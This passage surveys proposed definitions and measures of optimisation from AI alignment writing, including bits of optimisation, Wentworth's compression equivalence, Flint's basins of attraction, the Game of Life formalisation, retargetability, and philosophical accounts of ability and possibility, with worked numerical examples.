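|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 1.72 | 1.37 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 4.18 | 1.90 | 1.98 |
| 100% | infinite | 2 | 2 |

Garrabrant's score becomes infinite when success is certain, because the default gives failure some probability and the new distribution gives it none. Guaranteeing heads on a coin flip therefore scores the same as guaranteeing a lottery win. Nothing in the real world is quite certain, but even below 100% the score hardly distinguishes between an unlikely target and a far more unlikely one. Raising the chance of success to one half scores 0.99 bits if it started at one in a thousand, and 1.00 if it started at one in a million. Removing the last traces of failure raises the score much more, so the measure seems a bad fit for the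 idea of steering into a small target.

Swapping the distributions to give $D(q\,\|\,p)$ solves both problems. Guaranteed success then scores exactly Yudkowsky's number of bits, and raising the probability of success from one in a million to one half scores about 9 bits. The score is infinite only if the result was impossible by default. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel allow for other measures of disturbance, so this change seems compatible with their proposal.

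It also has precedent. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, modelled a decision-maker for whom finding a good action takes effort. It maximises expected utility minus a penalty of $\alpha\,D(q\,\|\,p)$, where $p$ is its initial policy, $q$ is the new one and $\alpha$ is the penalty per unit of information. The best $q$ is proportional to $p(x)\,e^{u(x)/\alpha}$. Cross and colleagues use the same rule for an optimiser, with their power $k$ equal to $1/\alpha$.

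Garrabrant's measure has two other awkward features. First, when an action makes things worse, the loss is the smallest disturbance that would bring the new situation back to the default level of expected utility. Dropping from a 25% chance of success to certain failure therefore counts as a loss of only 0.42 bits, while rising to certain success scores infinitely many. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel intend this for accidental damage, and suggest a different formula for deliberate sabotage. Second, the scores don't add up over time. Going from 25% to 75% in one step scores 0.79 bits, but stopping at 50% on the way scores 0.19 and then 0.21, about half as much in total. Swapping the distributions doesn't fix this. Shannon required the information in independent events to add up, and MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought that a similar rule for sequences of optimisation was the most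 promising direction for future work. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues later worked on a different quantity in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which adapts a method for inferring goals from behaviour.

### Bits from a code

Another approach is to get bits directly from the utilities. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, John Wentworth (2021) starts from the fact that efficient codes give common things short descriptions. Morse code, for example, uses a single dot for the letter "e" and four symbols for "q". In the best code for a given probability distribution $q$, a state $x$ takes $-\log_2 q(x)$ bits to describe. If we choose a distribution in which houses are very likely, a plot with a house has a much shorter description than a plot with a pile of timber, so building the house shortens the plot's description.

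Wentworth proved that maximising any utility function over a finite set of outcomes is equivalent to shortening descriptions in some code. One chooses $q$ so that

$$\log_2 q(x)=\alpha\,u(x)+\beta,$$

where $\alpha$ is any positive number and $\beta$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The expected description length is then a constant minus $\alpha$ times the expected utility, so the shortest expected description goes with the highest expected utility.

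Measuring utility in bits this way gives a number that depends on $\alpha$. With the original airport utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and $\alpha=1$, the three outcomes take 1.14, 1.64 and 2.14 bits to describe. The motorway averages 1.34 bits and the back roads 1.64, a difference of 0.3. With $\alpha=10$ the difference is 3 bits, although the passenger's preferences are the same. In both cases, the difference in bits is $\alpha$ times the difference in expected utility. Wentworth acknowledges in the post that there is a suitable code for every positive $\alpha$. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that the equivalence is correct but doesn't give a useful measure of optimisation.

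Wentworth nevertheless argued in the comments that compression gives a meaningful sense of large and small changes. A reader had described a world that takes 100 bits to specify, where somebody likes three quarters of the possible states and dislikes the rest. Specifying one of the liked states takes 99.58 bits, so satisfying this person completely saves less than half a bit. The reader thought this made the theory trivial, but Wentworth thought the result was right because such a large target is easy to hit. His answer is reasonable, but the saving of 0.42 bits is just Yudkowsky's measure for hitting a target with a default probability of three quarters. It comes from counting states, so it would be the same whatever utilities the person gave to the liked and disliked ones. Under one of Wentworth's codes, by contrast, a disliked state takes $\alpha$ bits more to describe than a liked one,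 and we are free to choose $\alpha$.

In physics, temperature fixes $\alpha$. Ortega and Braun give the example of squeezing a gas into a fraction of its original volume, which takes work proportional to the temperature and to the logarithm of the fraction. For choices, they require that gains in utility add up and that a decision-maker be more likely to choose more useful things. They prove that utility must then be $\alpha$ times the logarithm of the probability of choosing something, but $\alpha$ can be any positive number. Their earlier paper, *A conversion between utility and information* (2009), rescales utilities until they fit.

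One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested that real systems don't always pick the best option, and that we could infer the scale of their utilities from these lapses. If an agent picks tea twice as often as coffee, for example, we could say that tea is one bit better. MacDermott considered something similar for a ball that rolls into a large hole twice as often as a medium one, but saw a risk of circularity. If we define a system's utilities by what it usually does, and then measure how well it achieves them, it will tend to look successful. Also, a perfect optimiser never lapses, so we could learn from its behaviour how it ranks its options, but not how far apart they are in utility.

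### Making do with an ordering

Altair thinks that optimisation doesn't need a utility function. *Draft* says that the ordering of states is "emphatically not a utility function", because we can measure optimisation without knowing how much better one state is than another. In Altair's view, utilities are for choosing between gambles, as agents do. Suppose there are five states, ranked A to E from worst to best, and an agent has to choose between a 30% chance of B with a 70% chance of D, and a 40% chance of A with a 60% chance of E. The ranking alone can't settle this. Natural selection doesn't choose between gambles, since it only produces random mutations and some of the mutants die. Nor does gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts the network in whatever direction reduces its error.

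This separates two questions that the six requirements combine: how far a system has moved up an ordering, and whether it made good bets. If these questions are separate, the passenger's preference for the back roads isn't evidence against Yudkowsky's measure, which was never meant for choosing between bets. But this defence works only for outcomes that have already happened. If we average bits over possible outcomes, we treat the bits as utilities. When the five states are equally likely by default, Altair's gambles average 1.02 and 1.39 bits, which favours the gamble on E. That result assumes that E is exactly one bit better than D, and someone who thinks E is only slightly better has no reason to accept it.

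*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, a LessWrong post from May 2024, makes this objection in detail. It compares an agent that achieves the best or the third-best outcome with equal probability to a rival that achieves either the second-best or the fourth-best. According to the post, ranking the outcomes isn't enough to determine which agent optimises more. This is true only if the rival gets the second-best outcome more than half the time. If it does so nine times in ten, for example, we also need to know how far apart the outcomes are. If it does so no more than half the time, the first agent is at least as likely to reach any given rank or better, so the ranking alone puts it ahead.

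Outcomes that change over time are hard to compare even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose one plot has a fine house for ten years and then a ruin, while another has a plain cottage throughout. With only a ranking, we can compare the plots' best, worst or median years, but we can't take an average without numbers. Comparing best years favours an owner whose plot is excellent even once, while comparing worst years favours one who never lets the plot deteriorate. Requiring each state to be at least as good as the last would rule out anyone who accepts a temporary loss for a later gain.

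Altair replied that only the later state matters. If somebody values having once lived in a fine house, the memory is part of the later state and can count. However, the post scores only the agent's surroundings, so that an agent can't get a high score by rearranging its own mind, and this excludes the memory. The post also discusses turning the ranking into bits and adding them up over time. That works, but the best optimiser is then the one that collects the most reward, and the post expresses doubt that the ranking is still useful.

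Dovetail's main argument for orderings is their generality. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a page on its wiki, argues that a theorem with fewer assumptions applies to more of reality. An ordering of states and an ordering of times are enough to establish that a system is moving upwards. But according to the page, comparing how strongly two systems optimise usually requires more, such as probabilities or a utility function. The house-building learner requires more too. The year of training may make a fine house more likely, but also make it more likely that the money runs out and nothing gets built. In that case, we can't determine whether the year was progress overall just by ranking a fine house above a cottage and a cottage above an empty plot.

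## Optimisation as reaching a target despite disturbance

Bits and utilities score a result, but they don't show whether a system would still have reached it if somebody had interfered along the way. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) makes this the test of optimisation. It defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from many starting configurations towards a smaller set, and keeps doing so despite disturbances.

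The definition has four parts, which Flint illustrates with a team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, timber, power and a set of drawings:

- The configuration space contains every possible arrangement of what is in the chamber, including the builders.
- The target set contains the arrangements in which there is a house that matches the drawings.
- The basin of attraction contains the starting arrangements that lead to the target, which are roughly those with living builders and usable materials.
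- A disturbance is a change from outside while the system is running. If somebody sneaks in at night and removes a wall, the builders put it back the next day.

A large enough disturbance can push any optimising system out of its basin. If somebody scrambles the chamber so thoroughly that no builders are left, no house will appear, and Flint says the optimising system has died.

The system includes both the builders and the house, so we don't need to decide in advance which part is the optimiser. We also don't need to imagine the chamber without builders, as we would to calculate how improbable the house was.

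### Finding the square root of two

Flint's smallest example is a computer program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It starts with a guess $x$ and tries to make $(x^2-2)^2$ as small as possible. The slope of this function is $4x(x^2-2)$, and the program repeatedly subtracts a small multiple $s$ of the slope from its guess:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x-s\cdot 4x(x^2-2).$$

Flint's code uses a step size $s$ of 0.001, which takes over a thousand steps to settle. A step size of 0.05 is quicker to follow. At $x=1$ the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.2. The next two guesses are 1.334 and 1.393, which approach 1.414.

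If somebody overwrites the guess with 2 while the program runs, the slope becomes 16 and the next guess is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. The program then continues as before, whereas overwriting an important variable in most programs causes a crash or a wrong answer.

Flint gives the basin as every number that the computer can store as a guess, but it is smaller than that:

| Guess overwritten with | Next three guesses | Where it ends |
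|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2, 1.334, 1.393 | √2 |
| 3 | −1.2, −1.334, −1.393 | −√2 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −7.2, 64.6, −53,751 | grows without limit |

With this step size, any guess between 0 and about 2.65 leads to √2. If the guess is above about 3.46 or below about −3.46, each step overshoots by more than the last. A smaller step size widens the basin, and with Flint's own value a guess of 3 leads to √2. But no step size helps at 0, where the slope is zero and the program stops, and small negative guesses still lead to the negative root. One could add −√2 to the target set, since it minimises the function equally well, but then the program might return the wrong root. The definition still holds, but one has to work out the basin rather than assume it.

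### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Robustness is one of three dimensions along which Flint describes optimising systems. It is how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand, and how large those disturbances can be. A self-driving car can still reach its destination if somebody moves it to a different street, but it may not if somebody changes a few critical bits in its computer's memory.

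Duality is how cleanly a system divides into a part that optimises and a part it acts on. A robot moving a vase divides easily. The robot can cope if somebody shifts the vase, but slight damage to the robot may stop it from moving the vase at all. One reader pointed out that this kind of fragility doesn't reliably locate the optimiser, since a well-built AI should keep working when one of its servers fails. Flint agreed that duality is a poor guide to whether a system contains something like an AI.

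Retargetability is how easily a microscopic change can make a system steer just as well towards a different target. Changing a few memory cells can give the robot a new place to put the vase. No comparable change will make a ball in a valley roll somewhere else. A tree is in between, because giving it differently shaped leaves would require changing the genetic code in all of its cells at once.

It seems easier to change a system's target through what it senses than through what it does. Another reader observed that one can make a heating system aim for a warmer room by turning up the dial, or by tampering with its thermometer so that it reads too low. Tampering with the boiler is much less likely to work.

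### Balls, trees and billiard tables

A ball released anywhere in a valley rolls to the bottom, even if somebody nudges it on the way. Flint counts the ball and valley as an optimising system, though a weak one, since a barrier halfway down would stop the ball. Adding a robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. Flint concludes that optimisation is a matter of degree. But the robot also adds new weaknesses, since flipping one bit might disable it, and reversing a sign in its program might make it carry the ball to the top of the hill.

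A tree recovers from far more than the ball does, even though no robot is involved. Flint imagines a tree in a sealed space 100 metres across. Nearly every arrangement of the atoms in that space is a thin gas, and only a tiny fraction contain a fully grown tree. Starting from a seed or a sapling, the system moves towards that fraction, even if somebody cuts off branches. A tree felled at the base may sprout a new trunk. Flint concludes that the tree can't be divided into an optimiser and something optimised. Even the DNA can't be singled out as the optimiser, because every cell has a copy, and DNA does nothing without the cells that read it and the roots and leaves that feed them. He sets aside whether optimisation requires intentions, but thinks that the vast majority of optimising systems have no centralised mind.

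Flint uses moving billiard balls as an example of a system that doesn't optimise. If somebody moves one ball while the others are bouncing around, they all come to rest in different places than they otherwise would have, so the table doesn't return to any particular arrangement. However, this depends on how we describe the target. The balls stop moving whatever anyone does to them, so the table reliably reaches the target "no ball is moving". When a reader raised this, Flint agreed that a billiard table can qualify as an optimising system in the same way as a ball rolling downhill.

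A satellite raises the same problem. Flint says that it isn't an optimising system because a push leaves it in a new orbit, with no tendency to return to the old one. But if the target is wreckage on the ground, a satellite in a low orbit counts as one, because air resistance eventually brings it down. The essay is not fully consistent on this point, since it later uses a satellite as an example of a system that settles into a repeating cycle.

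### The bottle cap and the liver

Two of Flint's test cases come from Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*. Filan was criticising the idea that a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or acted randomly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle far better than no cap does, so by this standard it optimises for the water staying inside. Filan thinks the cap is just a rigid object made by somebody who wanted the water to stay there. He credits the bottle cap example to Abram Demski.

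Filan admits that the bottle cap isn't a very strong counterexample. Yudkowsky requires a goal to shorten the description of what happens, and "a rigid object of this shape" describes the cap's behaviour more briefly than any goal would. The liver is harder to dismiss because it is more complicated. Filan needs a working liver to stay alive and earn money, and it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would make him much richer. Yet it seems wrong to say his liver is optimising his bank balance.

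Flint's definition rightly excludes the bottle cap from being an optimiser. The water starts and stays inside the bottle, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. If somebody moves a water molecule outside, the cap does nothing to bring it back. One reader of Filan's essay imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. The reader suggested that this cap would be an optimiser because it would succeed in many more environments, including ones where people were trying to remove it.

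Flint's treatment of the liver is less convincing. A person trying to earn money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimising system. Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver is the part that optimises, just as it would be to ask whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. Filan replied that the liver clearly is an optimiser, since it keeps conditions in the body steady. But he was asking whether it optimises his income, and he thinks it does not.

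Flint's own test could have given that answer. The liver clears toxins that build up in the blood, but it does nothing to restore Filan's savings if he loses them. So we can apply the test to part of a system after all, as long as we ask which disturbances that part corrects.

In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan later described cases that fail in the opposite direction. They adapt a thought experiment from moral philosophy in which somebody freely does something that they would have been made to do anyway. Suppose a robot pushes a ball to the bottom of a valley while a second robot stands by, ready to take over if the first one fails. The first robot is doing the pushing, but the ball would end up in the same place without it, so comparing outcomes with and without it misses its role. Under Flint's definition, the spare robot makes the whole system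 more robust.

Filan wants a definition of optimisation that depends on a system's internal workings. He worries that people training an AI might unknowingly produce one that carries out its own optimisation. They would want to find this out from the code before running it. Flint's definition doesn't help much with that, because it concerns how a system behaves when disturbed. In a later review of his essay, Filan wrote that as far as he knew, nobody had developed the kind of definition he wanted.

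### Deciding what counts as small

The target set has to be smaller than the basin, but the definition doesn't include a way to measure either. One reader illustrated the problem with a program that also clears a thousand bits of memory unrelated to its task. Including those bits in the configuration space multiplies the number of starting configurations by $2^{1000}$ but leaves the target set the same size, so the program looks like an immensely powerful optimiser. Measuring robustness instead doesn't help, because each bit the program clears counts as another disturbance it corrects.

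The reader suggested using the simplest adequate configuration space. But people can disagree about which space is simplest, and the reader doubted anyone could prove that their answers would always be close.

A deeper problem is that, strictly speaking, no closed system fits the definition. The entropy of a closed system doesn't fall, so the system can't move from a large set of microscopic arrangements into a smaller one. A growing tree isn't a closed system, because it takes in sunlight and gives off heat, but another reader asked about a mushroom growing from spores in a sealed box. The mushroom looks more orderly than the soil it grew from, yet the contents of the box as a whole have become more disordered.

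Flint had anticipated part of this, and suggested either assuming an outside source of power or considering only a limited period. A limited period doesn't help, since entropy doesn't fall over short periods either. An outside source of power is more promising, but the system also needs a way to expel disorder. One participant estimated that it must expel at least one bit each time the set of possible states halves on the way from basin to target, much like Yudkowsky's switch. This seems right, but the system is then no longer closed, and Flint's approach was attractive partly because the system included everything.

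If we instead ignore microscopic details and count only things like the position of the ball, a metal bar seems to be an optimiser. Its temperature evens out no matter how we heat it. If we divide the bar into ten sections and distinguish 100 temperatures, there are $10^{20}$ possible patterns, and only 100 of them are uniform. The temperature also evens out again if somebody warms one end.

Flint responds to similar examples, such as a hot rock cooling down, by saying that nearly all microscopic arrangements have an even temperature, so the target set makes up almost the whole configuration space. Flint says the same about the universe drifting towards maximum disorder. But Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that this also applies to a ball rolling downhill, because there are vastly more ways for its energy to end up as heat in the ball and the ground than as movement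 of the ball. Both the ball and the bar fail if we count microscopic arrangements, and both pass if we count only what we can see, so neither method separates them as Flint does.

Dovetail accepts this consequence. Its wiki page *Defining optimization* treats attractors, the states that a system settles into, as real but boring optimisers, and treats only agents as interesting. Flint was similarly willing to count a black hole that swallows the middle of a galaxy, but he excluded a bomb because the wreckage could end up in too many different arrangements.

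A review posted under *The ground of optimization* objects that this leaves out what matters about AI. Bacteria, runaway global warming and a bubble of collapsing vacuum would all count as optimising, but they are very different dangers and need different remedies. The reviewer thinks agency is optimisation plus learning. Unlike a ball, which only rolls downhill, an agent can steer any world in a class without knowing beforehand which one it is in.

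The reviewer also calls the clause about disturbances redundant, because a system that stays inside its basin after a push will reach the target by definition. This is mathematically correct if the configuration space includes everything the push might change. The clause is still useful in practice because it draws attention to which changes leave the system in its basin.

### Solvers without a path and goals without an end

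John Wentworth objected that the definition requires a process that takes time. A program could minimise a bowl-shaped function by working out a formula for its slope and solving for the point where the slope is zero. The program would never improve a rough guess, yet it seems to be optimising.

Flint replied that such methods are rare in practice. Even the quadratic formula requires a square root, which computers usually find by successive approximation, and Flint thought that most software solves systems of linear equations in a similar way. That last claim is too strong, since standard software often solves them by direct elimination. Wentworth objected that these approximations solve only part of the problem. A program can improve its estimate of a square root step by step without improving its answer to the original question step by step. He thought this could matter for AI safety, because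 making each part of a system pursue the right goal might not make the whole system do so.

Another participant tried to fit Wentworth's solver into the definition by pointing out that the memory reserved for the answer can start with anything in it and always ends up containing the solution. Wentworth answered that this is true of any program that produces an output. His solver and Flint's program do respond differently to disturbance, though. If somebody overwrites the solver's answer after it has finished, nothing corrects it, whereas gradient descent corrects its guess for as long as it runs. So the definition covers processes that keep correcting towards a result, but not those that solve a problem in one go. Whether that counts against the definition depends on which of the two we want "optimisation" to mean.

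Some goals have no end state. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, gave the example of wanting to travel as fast as possible. A higher speed would always be better, so there is no set of configurations to aim for. Flint had noticed a similar problem with earning money, since a bank balance has no upper limit. Ngo and others suggested replacing the target set with a utility function and looking for systems that reliably increase its value.

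Flint worried that every system would then qualify, because one can always invent a ranking that it climbs. Ngo offered the counterexample of a rock in a box. If somebody moves the rock out, it just stays there. Flint agreed that only a utility function that rates everything the same would fit the rock, so the rock's degree of optimisation should be zero. He became more sympathetic to rankings, but still needed a way to measure how tightly a system confines itself relative to the range of states it could start from. Yudkowsky's bits would measure this if we took the default probabilities from the basin, but they would bring back the problem of choosing a baseline.

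The definition also has trouble with goals of keeping things as they are. One reader imagined a highly capable AI that guards a chess position for as long as it can, but stops caring once somebody disturbs the pieces. The AI might defend the board ingeniously, but the definition excludes it for the same reason as the bottle cap, because its target set is the same as its basin.

### More exact versions

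*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2021) tries to define Flint's terms precisely in a very simple world. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead, and fixed rules determine each cell's next state from its neighbours. An agent is a finite pattern of live cells, $p$. A context $c$ is the rest of the board, and $c(p)$ is the board with the pattern placed in it. A property $P$ is a set of boards. The pattern $p$ is robust for $P$ within a set of contexts $C$ if, for every $c$ in $C$, a game that starts from $c(p)$ eventually reaches a board in $P$. The basin of attraction is the largest $C$ for which this is true.

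For example, a pattern in the game called an eater can absorb small moving patterns called gliders and then return to its original shape. If the only other things on the board are gliders heading for the eater in the right way, the board always ends up empty apart from the eater. Krakovna and Kumar put the disturbance into the starting context, for instance as a glider that will hit the pattern after a hundred steps, rather than changing cells during a game.

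Krakovna and Kumar first counted the empty board as an optimising system, because small clumps of cells placed on it die out. They withdrew this when they realised that any finite pattern recovers in the same way from clumps placed far enough away. They also left open how to measure the size of a property or a set of contexts. One could count boards, count live cells or use the length of the shortest description, but none of these was clearly right.

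An unfinished and unsigned web page, *Robust Constraint*, starts from a different idea. It calls Flint's definition "way too lenient" because it includes a ball rolling downhill. It proposes to study constraints, which are conditions that limit what a system can do. Let $f(C)$ be the set of states compatible with a set of constraints $C$, let $\tau^t$ give every state that could follow $t$ steps later, and let $\Phi$ score each state. The constraints are robust to level $p$ at time $t$ if

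$$\inf\,\Phi\big(\tau^t(f(C))\big)\ge p,$$

which means that even the worst state that could follow scores at least $p$. If the constraints are a sound roof and dry foundations, for example, the condition might be that the house is still habitable in ten years, whatever the weather does.

Describing optimisation in terms of constraints avoids the complaint that anything can be said to optimise for whatever it does, because a constraint doesn't imply a purpose. But the formula applies only to the state at time $t$, although the page describes it as keeping the system in the target region for at least that long. It also admits the cases that cause problems elsewhere. A bottle cap is a robust constraint on water, and "the ball is somewhere in the valley" guarantees that the ball will later be at the bottom. The page suggests adding a second level, where one set of constraints acts on another,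 as when a person's plan leads them to put a cap on a bottle. That might exclude the ball, but the page ends before working this out.

### Changing the target

Krakovna and Kumar also define retargetability. A pattern is retargetable for a set of goals if, for each goal, some small change produces a pattern that is robust for that goal within the same set of contexts. A glider gun, which fires a steady stream of gliders, is retargetable for the four quarters of the board because one can rotate it. A pattern that works as a computer is retargetable for many outputs because one can change its input.

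They suspect that retargetability and robustness conflict. If a small change can redirect a system, so can a disturbance that happens to make that change. A stray glider that alters the computer's input will make it produce a different output just as reliably. The robot in the valley has the same weakness, but the ball doesn't.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, use "retargetable" for a broader property. They consider any procedure whose choice depends on some setting, such as a utility function. In their example, the video game character Pac-Man can be killed by a ghost, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible assignments. A procedure that maximises utility chooses death in two of them and fruit in four. Each assignment that favours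 death can be turned into two that favour fruit by swapping death's utility with either the cherry's or the apple's.

The general theorem concerns two sets of outcomes, $A$ and $B$. Suppose we can rearrange every setting that favours $A$ in $n$ ways to get settings that favour $B$, without ever getting the same setting twice. Then among all the rearrangements of any given setting, at least $n$ times as many favour $B$ as favour $A$. The proof is a counting argument. A procedure that always chooses death isn't retargetable, because no setting changes its choice.

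However, a procedure can meet the condition without steering at all. If it ignores its setting and picks one of the three outcomes at random, fruit is still always more likely than death. Turner and Tadepalli need only this weak condition for their argument that many kinds of decision-maker tend to keep their options open. Flint's version is more demanding because it requires the altered system to be as robust as the original.

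That requirement makes retargetability important for the relation between steering and ability. We must choose an ordering before we can calculate bits of optimisation, and a utility function before we can calculate a gain in utility, so each score describes success at one particular goal. Retargetability is the first of these notions to separate how well a system steers from where it steers. A ball is fairly good at getting to the bottom of a valley, but it has no general ability it could use to get anywhere else.

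Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, extended this idea in a comment on Flint's essay. He defined a task as an environment together with a target set. An object solves the task if adding it to the environment produces an optimising system for that target, and an object is more general if it can solve more tasks and more varied ones. Flint pointed out that a robot with a new destination in its memory is, strictly speaking, a different object. He suggested thinking of an agent as a template that becomes a particular object when a goal is inserted. Shah agreed that something like this was necessary, because behaviour alone can be misleading. He said he might be capable of locking puppies in cages, but nobody would learn this by watching him, since he wouldn't do it.

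The person who spent a year learning to build houses is in a similar position. Left alone with an empty plot and a pile of timber, they may do nothing, in which case nothing moves towards a house and there is no optimising system of that kind. If a client gives them a drawing of a cottage, they will build it and replace any wall that falls down. They would have built a prison if the drawing had shown one. Before the year of training, they could have done very little with either drawing.

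Flint's definition doesn't quite cover this, because it starts with a system that is already steering towards something. This also depends heavily on the change being small. Rearranging enough connections in an untrained person's brain would make them a builder too, and that change is also microscopic compared with a whole building site. To say that the trained person can build and the untrained person can't, we need a reason to count the drawing as a smaller change than the training. Counting the atoms that move won't necessarily give us one, but the length of the shortest description might, since a drawing of a cottage probably takes far less information to specify than a year's worth of carpentry.

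## Making things possible and making things happen

A trained builder with no client may never build a house, but training has put one within their reach. *Possibility and Could-ness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains this sense of reach using one of the simplest kinds of planning program. The program has a starting state, a goal and a list of actions that turn one state into another. It works forwards from the start and labels each state it finds a way to reach as "reachable". Its own actions get the label automatically, and the label then spreads to whatever follows from them. For example, if somebody can throw a rock, and a thrown rock would break the window, they can break the window. When the label spreads to the goal, the program has a plan but hasn't yet moved anything.

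Yudkowsky thinks the feeling of "I could do that" is how this labelling feels from the inside. The phrase is short for "I could do that if I wanted". In this sense, a person on a cliff could step off it, even if their brain works in a way that means they never will. "Could" has a different sense in "I could have a heart attack at any time", where it means only that the chance isn't negligible.

Retargetability gives the phrase "if I wanted" a meaning for people that it lacks for planets. One reader thought the phrase achieved nothing, because somebody who knows no astronomy might believe that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit and, after learning where it has to be, still insist that it could be elsewhere if it wanted to. For Mars, that just means "if Mars were different", because Mars has no goal that we could change separately from the rest of it. A person who wanted something else would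 have a different goal but the same knowledge and muscles, much as a builder given a new drawing can build something else with the same skills.

The program also has to work out what would follow from actions it will never take, which is technically difficult. If the program is deterministic, supposing that it takes one of these actions may be logically contradictory. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* discusses two approaches, one based on graphical models and the other on searching for proofs. We don't need either approach in everyday cases, such as predicting what would happen to somebody who stepped off a cliff.

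The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a more practical difficulty in the comments. We may never think of many of the things we could do, such as jumping off a cliff in a clown costume. So "reachable" can't mean only what somebody has already thought of, but it also can't include everything their movements could bring about.

### Skill and opportunity

Schwarz's *Ability and Possibility* gives the example of Maisy, who wants to open a safe but doesn't know the combination. She can turn the dial to any number, and some sequence of turns would open the safe, but it seems false that she can open it. If the lock takes three numbers from 0 to 99, there are a million possible sequences. Giving her the right one on a slip of paper would enable her to open the safe without changing the safe or her dexterity.

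Maisy has an opportunity, meaning that some course of action available to her would produce the outcome, whether or not she can find it. She lacks the skill, which is the capacity to find that course of action and carry it out. "Skill" here includes knowing a single combination, though philosophers often reserve the word for abilities that take practice.

Someone can have an ability without the chance to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from a court, with no racquet or ball, but still has the general ability to serve. The same player also has the specific ability when standing at the service line with a racquet and ball, because they then have everything they need to serve. J. L. Austin noticed that "can" covers all of this. As Kittle explains in *On General and Non-General Abilities* (2022), it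 may mean that someone has the ability, the chance, or both. A British citizen can apply for a passport in the second sense, even if they are unable to fill in the form.

The house-building learner has the skill to build a house but may lack the opportunity. A neighbour with an empty plot and a pile of timber has the opportunity, since some sequence of movements would turn the timber into a house, but doesn't know the sequence. A year of training would make a house possible for the neighbour, and a gift of land would make one possible for the learner. So changing either the person or their surroundings can make the same outcome possible.

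Yudkowsky says that possibility is in the mind, and challenges readers to describe the difference between a table that holds three apples and could hold a fourth, and one that holds three and couldn't. One reader suggested that the second table might be wired to a pressure-sensitive detonator. That seems a good answer as far as opportunity is concerned, because whether a fourth apple would set off an explosion depends on the wiring, not on what anybody believes.

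Some knowledge is useful because it shows that something can't be done. Yudkowsky's example is the problem of covering a board of 25 squares, with one missing, using 12 dominoes. If we colour the squares alternately, each domino covers one square of each colour. Depending on which square is missing, there are either 12 squares of each colour or 13 of one and 11 of the other. In the second case the dominoes can't cover the board, however skilled the person placing them is, and knowing this saves a long search.

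According to a traditional theory, having an ability means that you would succeed if you tried, which is close to Yudkowsky's "if I wanted". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several problems for this theory. A good golfer who misses an easy putt has tried and failed, but presumably still has the ability to make it. A hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime without having the ability to hit it. Both cases suggest that skill depends on how reliably attempts succeed across a range of situations.

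Another problem case is a person with a pathological horror of red sweets, who would take one if they chose to but can't bring themselves to choose it. In ordinary speech this person can't take the sweet, but by Yudkowsky's definition they can, just as somebody with no wish to die can step off a cliff. His definition is more useful for separating what an agent can do from what it wants.

How finely we describe the outcome also matters. The philosopher Anthony Kenny pointed out that he could pick a card that was red or black from a pack, but couldn't pick a red one on request, or a black one. If the cards are face down, his hand could land on a red card, so he has the opportunity to pick one. Secretly marking the backs would give him both abilities without moving any of the cards.

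A more recent theory says that someone can do a thing if some "practically available" action would achieve it if they tried. Dialling the right three numbers would open Maisy's safe, so whether someone who doesn't know the numbers can open it depends on whether dialling them is practically available to that person. The philosophers who proposed the theory don't try to define the phrase in simpler terms, so skill is a useful idea here but not a fully analysed one.

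Skills also differ in how many situations they cover. Kittle imagines four people who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards while music plays. The first needs a particular song, the second needs heavy metal, the third needs classical music, and the fourth can use any music. If the room is silent, none of them has the opportunity, but the fourth still has a much broader skill than the first.

### Preparing and doing

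Benson-Tilsen's *Possibilizing vs. actualizing* groups skills and opportunities under the term "possibilising", which means making something possible for an agent to do. This includes gathering tools and resources, gaining understanding and skill, making plans and getting other people on board. Actualising is actually doing something, such as achieving a goal or having an impact. He wants to know whether an agent can make a large effect on the world possible without having large effects itself, partly because possibilising seems safer. He is unsure whether the distinction is real, and asks for either a better analysis of it or a demonstration that it isn't real.

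In Benson-Tilsen's first case, a step along a path makes the next step possible, so it fits his definition of possibilising. But it also moves the walker forwards, and the steps it makes possible are of the same kind. He calls this mere progress and concludes that his definition is incomplete.

Speedcubers, who solve Rubik's cubes as fast as they can, are a clearer case. They look at the scrambled cube and work out the moves, put it down, then pick it up again and turn its faces. Before that, they had to learn how to solve cubes in general. They can't turn the faces to the solution first and only then work out the moves. An architect works on a complicated house in a similar way, visiting the site, going away to think and draw, and coming back to build.

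A concept can do the same for a whole class of problems. Someone who doesn't know that glass bends different colours of light by different amounts will be puzzled when their lenses produce coloured blurs, and will have to make and test each new lens to find out how bad the blur is. With the concept, they can predict much of the blur from the lens's design.

The last main case is a proof of concept. When Benson-Tilsen wants to write a complicated program and isn't sure that he can, he starts with a crude version of whichever part seems least likely to work. For example, someone who has never made a website might first check that they can get anything to appear at a web address. The result may be useless, but it shows that the uncertain part can be made to work.

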